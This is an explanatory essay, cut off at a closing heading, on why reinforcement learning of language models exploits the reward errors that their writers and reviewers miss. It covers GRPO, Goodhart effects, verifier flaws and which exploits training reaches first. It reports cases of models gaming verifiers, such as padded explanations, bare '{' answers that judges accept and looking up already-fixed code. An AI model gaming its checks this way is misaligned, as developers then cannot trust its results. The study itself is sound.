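# Why policy optimization concentrates on the reward errors its writer fails to see

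## The argument and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers use it to teach large language models to write software, solve mathematics problems and operate other programs. The score stands in for what the developers want. A program that passes its tests usually works, but some faulty programs also pass, and a model trained on test results can learn to produce those too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

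According to one argument about reward hacking, a model ends up exploiting the flaws in its score that the score's writer overlooked, because the writer checks the score and repairs the flaws they notice. The same writer, whether a person or a model, may well overlook those flaws again when inspecting the results. If this argument is right, a trained model's mistakes will tend to be the ones its developers are worst placed to catch.

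### Policies, rewards and verifiers

Given a prompt, a language model builds its output piece by piece, drawing each piece at random with probabilities that its internal parameters fix. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different outputs. A policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt; the usual symbol is $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$. A reward is a number $R(x, y)$ that scores one output to one prompt. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward over a collection of prompts $D$:

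$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)]$$

The task enters this formula only through $R$. Anything the developers wanted but did not include in $R$ has no direct influence on which outputs training reinforces.

A verifier is any program or model that computes the score during training. For mathematics and code, it can be a fixed program. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives two standard examples, a symbolic checker for answers and a suite of unit tests, which are small programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. Many tasks have no exact check, so developers often use a language model as the verifier. This kind of verifier is called a judge, and it typically checks each output against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

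A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and still used for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For each prompt the policy produces a group of outputs, 64 per question in the original experiments. The verifier scores all of them, and each output gets an "advantage", its own score minus the group's average:

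$$A_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)$$

The update then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) omits this step.) Two further terms limit the size of each update and keep the policy close to a reference model, usually the model training started from.

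When every output in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Several task builders whom Barber and Denain interviewed for the research group Epoch AI therefore want a task to yield at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. On a task that hard, a single success gets an advantage close to 1, whether or not its score is correct.

### Who writes the reward

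People still write many rewards. The 18 people who spoke or wrote to Barber and Denain said that start-ups, data vendors and the AI companies' own staff build training tasks together with their graders, typically for $200 to $2,000 per task. The quality they named most consistently was robustness against reward hacking, and one founder described needing "many many iterations" to get it. A researcher also wondered how to make sure that hired task writers were "not just using LLMs", so some rewards credited to people may come from a language model.

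Openly model-written rewards go back at least to *Eureka* (2023), in which OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote reward code for simulated robots and revised it based on training results. The rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one benchmark suite and on 15 of 20 in another. Most of them correlated only weakly with the human versions, so a reviewer cannot treat a difference from what they would have written as a sign of error. Text2Reward, from the same period, generated reward code from a description of the task and a compact representation of the simulated environment.

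In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) audited rewards that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid-world puzzles. They found two main faults. Bonuses for intermediate steps accumulated, and the code relied on wrong interpretations of the environment's data fields and actions. In one puzzle, where the agent must get past lava, agents trained on the model's first attempt at a reward succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% for agents rewarded only for finishing, although results varied a good deal from run to run.

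Language models now also write tests and checking programs used to train large models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes one such procedure. An agent (a language model that can run commands and use tools) gathers data on a subject such as travel and invents a task. It then writes two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that verifies solutions. If the verification function rejects the solution, the agent edits either function until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process. The team discarded tasks that the model failed in all of 100 attempts, which left 4,417. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), one model similarly writes the task, the reference solution and the tests together, and the task enters training only if that solution earns full reward from those tests.

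Making a solution and its test agree removes inconsistencies between them, but not a misunderstanding that went into both. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, counts this among the field's central problems, since a test's expected values can agree with a faulty program.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, used more outside information. To make each task, agents removed a working feature from an open-source project, described what was missing, and wrote tests by running the original code and recording what it did. A coding agent then attempted each task four times, and a reviewing agent compared the attempts with the description and the test results. The team threw out any task where this review found tests that passed wrong code or failed correct code. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on the remaining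 5,545 tasks with GRPO, using 32 attempts per task and a pass-or-fail reward.

Training raised the model's pass rate on DeepSWE, a separate software benchmark, from 10.0% to 21.7%. Training on even 3,000 of these tasks gave better results than training on about 8,000 that had not been cleaned or filtered. That suggests the checks removed errors that mattered. But they also removed leaked solutions and tasks that a screening model always passed or always failed, so it is unclear how much the reviewing agent contributed. Running the original code gives the right expected value only for inputs that an agent tries.

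Judging has moved the same way. For tasks without an exact check, the network being trained in *DeepSeek-V4* also acts as the judge, using rubrics, and training improves it in both roles at once. Models can also write the rubrics. As a safeguard against bad ones, the verifier in *C2* (2026) first labels each rubric helpful or misleading, then judges without those it labels misleading.

### The leap-day example

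In this invented example, a language model sets up a training task, which is to write a function that counts the days between two dates. The model also writes five tests for the function.

| Start | End | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2025 | 4 May 2025 | 0 |
| 3 March 2025 | 10 March 2025 | 7 |
| 1 June 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 30 |
| 15 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 61 |
| 10 January 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 365 |

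None of the five tests crosses 29 February, though they look sensible and include a zero, a change of month and a change of year. A function that assumes every February has 28 days therefore passes them all and gets full reward. For the interval from 28 February to 1 March 2024, it returns 1, but the correct answer is 2.

A reward error is a flaw that makes the reward score some kind of output higher or lower than it deserves. The error in these tests is over-crediting, which means scoring an output too high. A test with a wrong expected value can err in the other direction by failing correct code, but only over-crediting rewards work that wasn't done. An exploit is an output that earns reward through an over-crediting error without doing the intended task. It need not be deliberate, since a policy may write the leap-day function simply because short date code is common.

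Suppose GRPO draws a group of four outputs for this prompt: one correct function, one that ignores leap days, and two that crash. Their scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average is ½ and the advantages are +½, +½, −½ and −½. The update reinforces the correct function and the one that ignores leap days equally.

Real test suites have similar gaps. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four language models write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions and checked which unusual inputs the tests included. Where a null (missing) value was relevant, the tests included one in 34.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for empty inputs, 23.8% for negative numbers and more than 93% for simple true-or-false inputs. Nobody trained a policy on these tests, so the figures show where over-credited programs could pass, but not how often a policy would find them. Shi and colleagues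 also note that human testers have long shown the same preference for ordinary inputs, so replacing the model with a human reviewer may help less than hoped.

### Three steps and two conclusions

The reward writer is the person or model that wrote the reward code, tests, rubric or judging prompt. The reviewer is whoever inspects the reward or the trained policy's outputs and decides whether they are acceptable; often this is the writer again. The argument then has three steps:

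1. Training moves the policy towards outputs that the reward over-credits.
2. The over-crediting errors still in the reward are the ones its writer did not notice.
3. A reviewer who resembles the writer fails to notice them again.

Step 1 is about the training method and applies no matter who wrote the reward. It applies to obvious errors as much as subtle ones, because a blatant exploit earns as much reward as a well-hidden one, provided the policy sometimes produces it.

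Step 2 explains why blatant errors should be rare, since the writer has already fixed them. This is almost true by definition, but writers sometimes leave in errors they know about. For example, one researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass the same unit tests while some are better engineered than others. People in the field know that the tests miss this difference, but the error remains because good engineering is hard to grade.

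Most of the weight falls on step 3, an empirical claim about people and models. The reviewer has one advantage that the writer lacked, an actual output to look at, and recognising a fault is often easier than thinking of it in advance. (This is close to what researchers call the generator–verifier gap, the difference between how well a system produces good outputs and how well it recognises them.)

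The argument can support a strong conclusion or a weak one. The strong conclusion is that training finds exactly the exploits the writer would miss on review. The weak conclusion is that the writer would miss a larger share of the exploits that training finds than of all the over-crediting errors in the reward during drafting.

Both conclusions rely on steps 1 and 2, but the strong one also needs step 3 to hold without exception. The weak one needs only that the writer is more likely to miss an error on review if they missed it the first time. Suppose a draft reward has ten over-crediting errors. The writer repairs six, and the policy exploits the other four. When the writer reviews those exploits, they recognise three as errors and accept one. The share of errors that the writer would miss on review has risen from one in ten to one in four, so the weak conclusion is true, but the strong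 one is false for three of the four exploits.

The three steps don't support the claim that training finds every error the writer would miss, though "exactly" might also suggest that. If a policy never writes a function that ignores leap days, the gap in the date tests never raises its reward.

### Unforeseen errors and blind spots

Step 3 depends on whether the writer recognises the exploit when shown it. Two writers might produce the same five date tests and then look at the function that gives every February 28 days. The first, who had simply not thought of leap years, sees the problem at once and adds a test for 28 February to 1 March 2024. This gap was an unforeseen error, meaning one that the writer did not anticipate but recognises when shown an output that exploits it. The second writer tries a few more ordinary dates, gets the right answers and approves the function. In this case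 the gap is a blind spot, a reward error that the writer fails to recognise even when shown the exploit.

The strong conclusion is true only of blind spots, and many known exploits are not blind spots. An interviewee of Barber and Denain mentioned models that "solve" a programming task by looking up later versions of the same project, which already contain the fix. A task builder who forgot to delete those versions would easily recognise the trick in a log of the model's commands. It is still unclear what share of exploits the strong conclusion describes.

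Nearly everyone knows about leap years, so few competent programmers would be the second writer. Not as many remember that 1900 was not a leap year, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. A writer who does not know this rule could add the missing test for 2024 and still give full reward to a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year. That function counts 2 days from 28 February to 1 March 1900, when the correct answer is 1. If the writer checked this answer by hand, they would also get 2 and accept it.

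## How training finds a reward's errors

Step 1 of the argument holds that training moves a policy towards outputs that the reward over-credits. The effect already appears in a single choice, before any training. Write an output's reward as its true quality plus an error:

$$R = Q + E$$

A positive $E$ means that the reward scores the output too high. Suppose the errors average zero across everything the policy might produce. Best-of-N selection draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. An output can win because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and usually both contribute. The winner's error is therefore positive on average, even though the average candidate's error is zero.

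In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that decision analysts who estimate the value of several options and pick the highest should expect disappointment on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky combined this result with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Arbital's encyclopedia entry on the combination, *Goodhart's Curse*, points out that selection also favours options whose value is hard to estimate. Its example has five actions worth 10 each, with estimates typically off by 2, and five actions worth −20 each, with estimates typically off by 100. One of the bad actions gets the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

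### A choice among 1,000 candidates

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs for one prompt, and the reward for each is the sum of its quality and an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula by which the largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. The reward's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, so the highest reward averages 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to this on average, so the output with the highest reward has an average quality of about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the output were selected on quality directly.

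The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

| Candidates | Winner's reward | Winner's quality | Quality if selecting on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between the second and third columns is the overstatement, and it grows slowly with the number of candidates. The largest of $K$ standard normal draws is on the order of $\sqrt{2 \log K}$, a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-N selection. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the overstatement only from 2.3 to 3.4.

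The share of the winner's lead that is error depends on the share of the variance in reward that is error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the change that scores highest. It gives the overstatement in the winning score as $(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, and $h^2$ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences. In the 1,000-candidate case, $h^2$ is ½, so half of the winner's lead is error. If error made up a tenth of the variance, it would make up a tenth of the lead.

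Requiring a score above a threshold also selects for error, even with a single candidate. Suppose a change makes a system worse by $e$, and its effect is measured with normal noise of standard deviation $e$. The change looks like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases the measurement error averages 1.53$e$, so on average the change appears to be a gain about half as large as its true harm.

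Selection still helps in the normal case, since quality rises with every row of the table. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that the winner's quality equals the correlation between reward and quality times the expected maximum. The correlation here is 0.71, so the flawed reward gives 71% of the quality that perfect selection would, however many candidates there are. It needs roughly 250,000 candidates to match a perfect choice among 1,000. They also point out that this model predicts a slower climb and never a decline, so a decline must come from errors of another kind.

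### When more search stops helping

One such kind of error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. If the chance shrinks at least exponentially, the tail is light.

If errors are normally distributed, an extremely high reward most likely comes from fairly high quality combined with a fairly large error, because the probability of each drops so steeply at more extreme values. If errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, the reward more likely comes from one enormous error, so it carries almost no information about quality.

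*Whether or Where* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives how the winner's quality changes as the number of candidates grows, assuming that quality has an upper limit and error is independent of it. With normal errors, the winner's quality keeps rising towards the limit. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off above the starting average. With heavy-tailed errors, it may rise for a while but eventually falls back to the quality of a randomly picked output.

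The largest error grows faster with search when errors are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tails with a parameter $\theta$, which is 2 for normal errors and below 1 for heavy tails. The largest error among $K$ candidates grows like $(\log K)^{1/\theta}$. Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles $\log K$, which multiplies the largest error by about 1.4 when $\theta$ is 2 and by about 4 when $\theta$ is ½.

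Whether errors are independent of quality matters as much as the tail of the error distribution. If errors vary most among bad outputs, as in Yudkowsky's ten actions, even normally distributed errors can make the output with the highest reward worse than one picked at random. Gui and colleagues saw this in a simulation where the reward's overall ranking accuracy was still 0.83.

Reddy and Karmakar produced a decline in performance with small, real programs written in a language of six instructions. A simple learned verifier scored programs by their length and short instruction patterns, without running them. As the number of candidates grew, the share of test cases that the chosen program passed peaked near 512 candidates, then fell to 10% at 2,048, compared with 8% for a random program. When programs were chosen by running them, the share reached 83%. In a richer language, the quality of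 the learned verifier's choices levelled off instead of declining.

GRPO and similar methods keep a policy close to its starting point with a penalty that is usually proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's output probabilities differ from the old ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward has a heavy tail and exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so one output in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that raises this to one in 200 adds at least 5 to its average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.04. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so average quality has hardly changed. With a standard normal reward, raising the average by 5 requires a KL divergence of at least 12.5. Under a heavy tail, a policy can always find a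 larger gain at a smaller KL divergence by concentrating on still rarer scores.

The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training reaches them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to move far from the starting policy, and it may gain quality on the way. They also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, a weak enough penalty allows large gains in quality, though they doubt that real errors are independent. Scores from the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed.

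Zhang and colleagues had to create a heavy tail to study one in training. They raised a learned reward's scores to a high power, keeping their sign, and then trained a small language model with GRPO and a KL penalty. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the training reward kept rising, but scores from a stronger reward model, which stood in for true quality, rose and then collapsed. Raising scores to a power in this way never changes which of two outputs scores higher, so best-of-N selection would have chosen the same outputs as before, but gradient training also depends on the size of the scores. A different penalty, which is larger when any one output becomes far more likely, prevented the collapse.

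It is less clear how often ordinary rewards fail this way. Gui and colleagues tested 65 pairings of a task with a learned reward model on existing sets of outputs and found few failures, all in code generation. But each set had only 32 outputs per prompt, so the test would have missed failures that appear only with more search.

### From selection to gradient updates

Heavy tails can't explain failures under a pass-or-fail reward, because no output can score above 1. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They sort outputs into correct ones, $G$, wrong ones that the verifier accepts, $H$, which they call hacks, and rejected ones, $N$. Hacks are exploits in the sense used here. For simplicity, the verifier accepts every correct output. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and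 $q$ the hacked share, the fraction of accepted outputs that are hacks. The average reward is $p$, whatever the value of $q$.

In the leap-day example, the correct function and the faulty one received the same advantage. That does not mean they grow equally, because all outputs depend on the same parameters, and an update that makes one output likelier changes the probabilities of others. For each group, let $\bar{s}$ be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. This is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases that probability fastest, in proportional terms. The update from the average reward is then

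$$g = p(1-p)\,\big[(1-q)\,\bar{s}_G + q\,\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_N\big]$$

It moves the policy towards accepted outputs, in proportion to their shares, and away from rejected ones. The hacked share grows if this update raises the probability of hacks by a larger proportion than that of correct outputs, which means that $(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G) \cdot g$ is positive. Substituting $g$ gives the condition

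$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G) \cdot (\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct outputs. Suppose short date functions crash less often than long ones. Training against crashes then favours shorter code, and leaving out the leap-year rule makes a function shorter. Leakage can also be negative. If the policy learns to avoid crashes by handling unusual inputs carefully, that habit may also lead it to include the leap-year rule.

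The second term, hack bias, reflects the hacks' own contribution to the update. It is never negative, and for given directions it grows with the hacked share, so the more hacks the policy produces, the more of each update comes from rewarding them. Once the verifier accepts everything, the factor $p(1-p)$ falls to zero and training stops at whatever hacked share it has reached, because nothing in the reward moves the policy back towards correct outputs.

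In the simplest case, each group has one output and each output has its own parameter. The hacked share then grows if the hack is more common than the correct output and shrinks if it is less common. Real networks share parameters across outputs, which can change this result, so the condition needs both terms.

Correctness can rise even as hacks make up a growing share $q$ of accepted outputs. The probability of a correct output is $p(1-q)$, where $p$ is the acceptance rate, so it falls only when the loss from a rising $q$ outweighs the gain from a rising $p$. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of outputs at first and 20% of those are hacks, so 40% of all outputs are correct. If acceptance rises to 90% and the hacked share to 50%, the correct share rises to 45%. If the hacked share rises to 60% instead, the correct share falls to 36%, although the reward has nearly doubled.

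Moya and colleagues observed both outcomes in simulations of simple one-step decisions. When hacks made up 10% of accepted outputs at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also used GRPO to train a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The set-up made this easy, because the model's earlier training had included as many hacks as correct answers. The result shows how completely a policy can shift towards an exploit it already produces, but not how often exploits are this common when ordinary training begins.

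The growth condition assumes exact, continuous updates and a fixed verifier, and it describes only the direction of change at one moment. The language-model experiment, which used sampled and finite updates, suggests that the basic effect does not depend on those idealisations.

If the reward allows partial marks, an over-credited output can do harm without earning the top score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a bad output that is more common than the best one at the start of training and earns a reward above the policy's average but below the best output's. Training can stall around this bad output for a long time.

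### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose that at the start of training, one in 1,000 date functions ignores leap days, and the tests wrongly pass it but judge all the others correctly. A reviewer who compares the tests' results with correct labels on a sample of outputs finds that the tests are 99.9% accurate. If training raises the share of functions that ignore leap days to one half, the same tests are wrong about half of the outputs.

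*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* calls this an error-regret mismatch. Regret is how much worse the trained policy is than the best one available. The paper proves that a sufficiently low error on test data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a policy can do well on the learned reward and still have high regret. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point does not remove the problem.

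Training finds a reward's errors because it changes which outputs the reward has to score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs and then scores outputs that are increasingly different from them. Refitting the reward model during training, with more weight on examples typical of the current policy, gave better results in summarisation and chat.

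*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) gives a bound that multiplies the reward's typical error on the starting policy's outputs by a factor that grows as selection moves away from that policy. For the best of 1,000 outputs, the factor is about 22. The winner's average error in the earlier example was only 2.3 times the typical error, so the bound describes a worst case. The worst case is still the relevant one for a reviewer who doesn't know where the errors lie.

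Gui and colleagues show that when a reward is used to pick the best of many outputs, only a small part of the distribution matters. The best of 64 outputs comes from the top 1% of the reward's ranking about half the time. A defect confined to that 1% barely changes the reward's average accuracy, but it can affect about half of all choices. A defect in the top thousandth has little effect until someone selects from around 1,000 outputs, so a trial that selects from 100 could easily miss it.

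The direction of the errors can matter more than their average size. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The rules covered only 124,416 cases, so a program could work out exactly which features of a request decided each outcome, and the true reward was known for every explanation. They then trained the model on flawed verifiers and recorded both the verifier's score and the true reward.

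One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing extra ones was not penalized. The model learned to pad its explanations. Its training reward reached 0.940 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised true reward to 0.871. Padding did damage in all ten repetitions, though the amount varied. Another verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Its average error was more than twice as large, but nearly every output soon received full reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates. True reward ended at 0.714. Verifiers that confused some features but still ranked explanations mostly correctly did no harm.

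### How far training resembles an adversary

The update rule uses only the policy's outputs and their rewards. It contains no estimate of true quality and no model of the writer or reviewer, so training can produce a policy that passes every test and fails the task without aiming to deceive anyone. Arbital makes the same point about an optimiser that finds loopholes in a wish, "not because it is an evil genie" but because upward errors are unusually common among very high scores.

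Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal:

- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise, as with the 1,000 candidates.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches unusual cases in which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Error-regret mismatch is close to this.
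- **Causal:** an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters a student's grades.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with different goals, causes the breakdown.

Training on a fixed reward can produce the regressional and extremal kinds without any such agent. If a policy came to pursue its own goals, the adversarial category could apply to that policy, but still not to the update rule.

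Comparing training to an adversary helps decide how to test a reward. Average accuracy on typical outputs offers little protection against an adversary or a long training run. Even after one error is fixed, further training can reinforce an exploit of another.

Comparing training to an opponent misleads readers about which exploits to expect. An opponent would look for the most damaging output that passes, or the one a reviewer is least likely to notice. The update rule favors neither, and in many cases it also makes correct outputs more common. Gradient training reinforces only outputs the policy has produced, whereas an opponent could read the tests and find a weakness that no output has yet exploited.

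Reddy and Karmakar compared persuading a judge with selecting the answers it over-scores. They prompted a language model to write answers that would score higher than they deserved, but this did not raise the judge's scores. Selecting the over-scored answers from a pool of honest attempts produced gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the true one. They concluded that the pressure at work was "selection, not persuasion". However, their adversary was only prompted, and a policy trained against the judge might learn to persuade it.

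## Which errors a policy exploits, and in what order

A training run reinforces only outputs that the policy produces and the verifier accepts, so many of a reward's errors never affect training. Suppose every prompt asks for the date function from the earlier example, each update uses 256 outputs, and the writer of the tests has overlooked two errors. The tests pass functions that ignore leap days, which the starting policy writes 5% of the time. They also record a pass when the submitted code shuts the test program down early, which the policy's code does once in 100,000 attempts. The first error produces about 13 undeserved rewards per update, and the second produces about one every 390 updates, so a run of 300 updates could easily end without any from the second.

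Rare outputs matter little even without sampling. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses an idealised case in which each update accounts for every possible output, weighted by its probability. Wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable outputs still barely change the resulting policy. For this guarantee to hold, however, the outputs must be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.

A rare exploit can therefore still take over if training continues. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from an AI training company, describes a small model that wrote stories about an ancient forest while a hidden reward favoured one word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start and reached half of them after 11 updates. "Copper" started at 0.3% and took 45 updates to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was in 48% of stories when training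 stopped after 100 updates. A model is much more likely to produce a single word by chance than to find a working trick against a test program, so we can infer little from these times about other exploits.

### Exposure as a predictor

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether measurements taken before training can predict which exploit a policy finds first. The policy was a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one and passed or failed it. Judges of this kind sometimes pass responses that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 of these patterns.

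They measured two rates for each pattern. Its propensity is the share of the starting policy's outputs that show it, which they estimated from 4,000 samples. Its false-positive rate is the share of 471 test problems on which the judge accepts it as a correct answer. Exposure is the product of the two:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Each update used 256 outputs, so multiplying this product by 256 gives the expected number of rewards for the pattern per update at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues usually report exposure as this number.

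The original model almost never produced the patterns (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. They made three versions of the starting policy, changing each pattern's share of the examples between versions to 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. A judge's false-positive rates stayed the same across the versions while the policy's propensity to produce each pattern changed, so they could separate the two influences.

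The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 updates each, with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong but accepted outputs of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure (false-positive rate times propensity) in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

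A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether policies will exploit it. Two of the judges were a specialised verifier and the model it was made from. The verifier was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

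Exposure also predicted when a pattern took hold. Each pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then, and the number of updates this took was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. The fitted curve gives about 138 updates for a pattern that starts with 2 rewards per update and about 67 for one that starts with 4.

Six further runs tested the product more directly. Each starting policy had only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and in each run one factor alone would have predicted the wrong pattern. In two runs, the policy produced fake system messages slightly more often than unsupported claims of correctness, but the judge accepted the claims three times as often, and the claims took hold first. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take hold first in all six runs.

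Exposure has a smaller advantage over simpler measures in predicting whether training exploits a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97% of the time and a higher false-positive rate 94% of the time. A reviewer who knew only the judge's false-positive rates could therefore predict fairly well which patterns training would exploit.

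Three control runs without the planting produced no exploitation. In those conditions, even a judge that accepted everything would have given the patterns an exposure below 0.03 rewards per update, about 70 times too low. The results therefore cover only the order in which one small policy takes up exploits it can already produce, among 14 known patterns. They don't show how often ordinary training makes such exploits available.

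Policies sometimes discover weaknesses in existing judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes such cases. In one, 94% of a policy's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 repetitions of a mathematics run collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

In the main experiment of Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited reward errors only in runs on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy problems five to seven times. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, seven showed exploitation only on the hard set, and none showed it only on the easy set. On easy problems, even patterns with up to 9.4 expected rewards per update did not become more common.

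The difference fits the way GRPO calculates advantages. Lyu and colleagues used the version that divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of eight outputs of which the judge accepts a share $q$, the average score is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted output scores 1, so its advantage is

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

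| Accepted outputs out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| 4 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| 6 | +0.5 | −1.6 |
| 7 | +0.4 | −2.5 |

On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only accepted output in its group, which gives it an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six outputs on an easy problem, an exploit among them gets an advantage of about 0.5. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted around a fifth of outputs on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so a typical accepted exploit got about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard set.

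Rejections matter too, because no judge accepted these patterns every time. If $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that the judge accepts, a pattern's expected advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{false-positive rate} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Whether a pattern that the judge accepts half the time grows in training depends on how often the judge accepts outputs overall. If the judge accepts 20% of all outputs, the expression is +0.75 and the pattern tends to grow. If the judge accepts 65%, the expression is −0.31 and training suppresses the pattern. Weighting this expression by propensity separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did. The hard and easy sets drew on different collections of problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

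Prime Intellect found that easy tasks can also encourage exploitation. The model had to follow writing rules while a hidden bonus rewarded the word "silver". When the reward required following every rule but no output could do so, "silver" appeared in half of the outputs after 38 updates. Reaching that level took 47 updates with a single, very easy rule and 77 with seven rules on which the model could make steady progress.

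The two results are compatible because the rewards differ. A text could follow the writing rules and also contain "silver", so once the rules were easy to follow, the bonus was the only reward left to gain. In the mathematics runs, an exploit replaced a solution and could never score higher than a correct one. Easy tasks protect against exploits only in the second case.

### Which errors do harm

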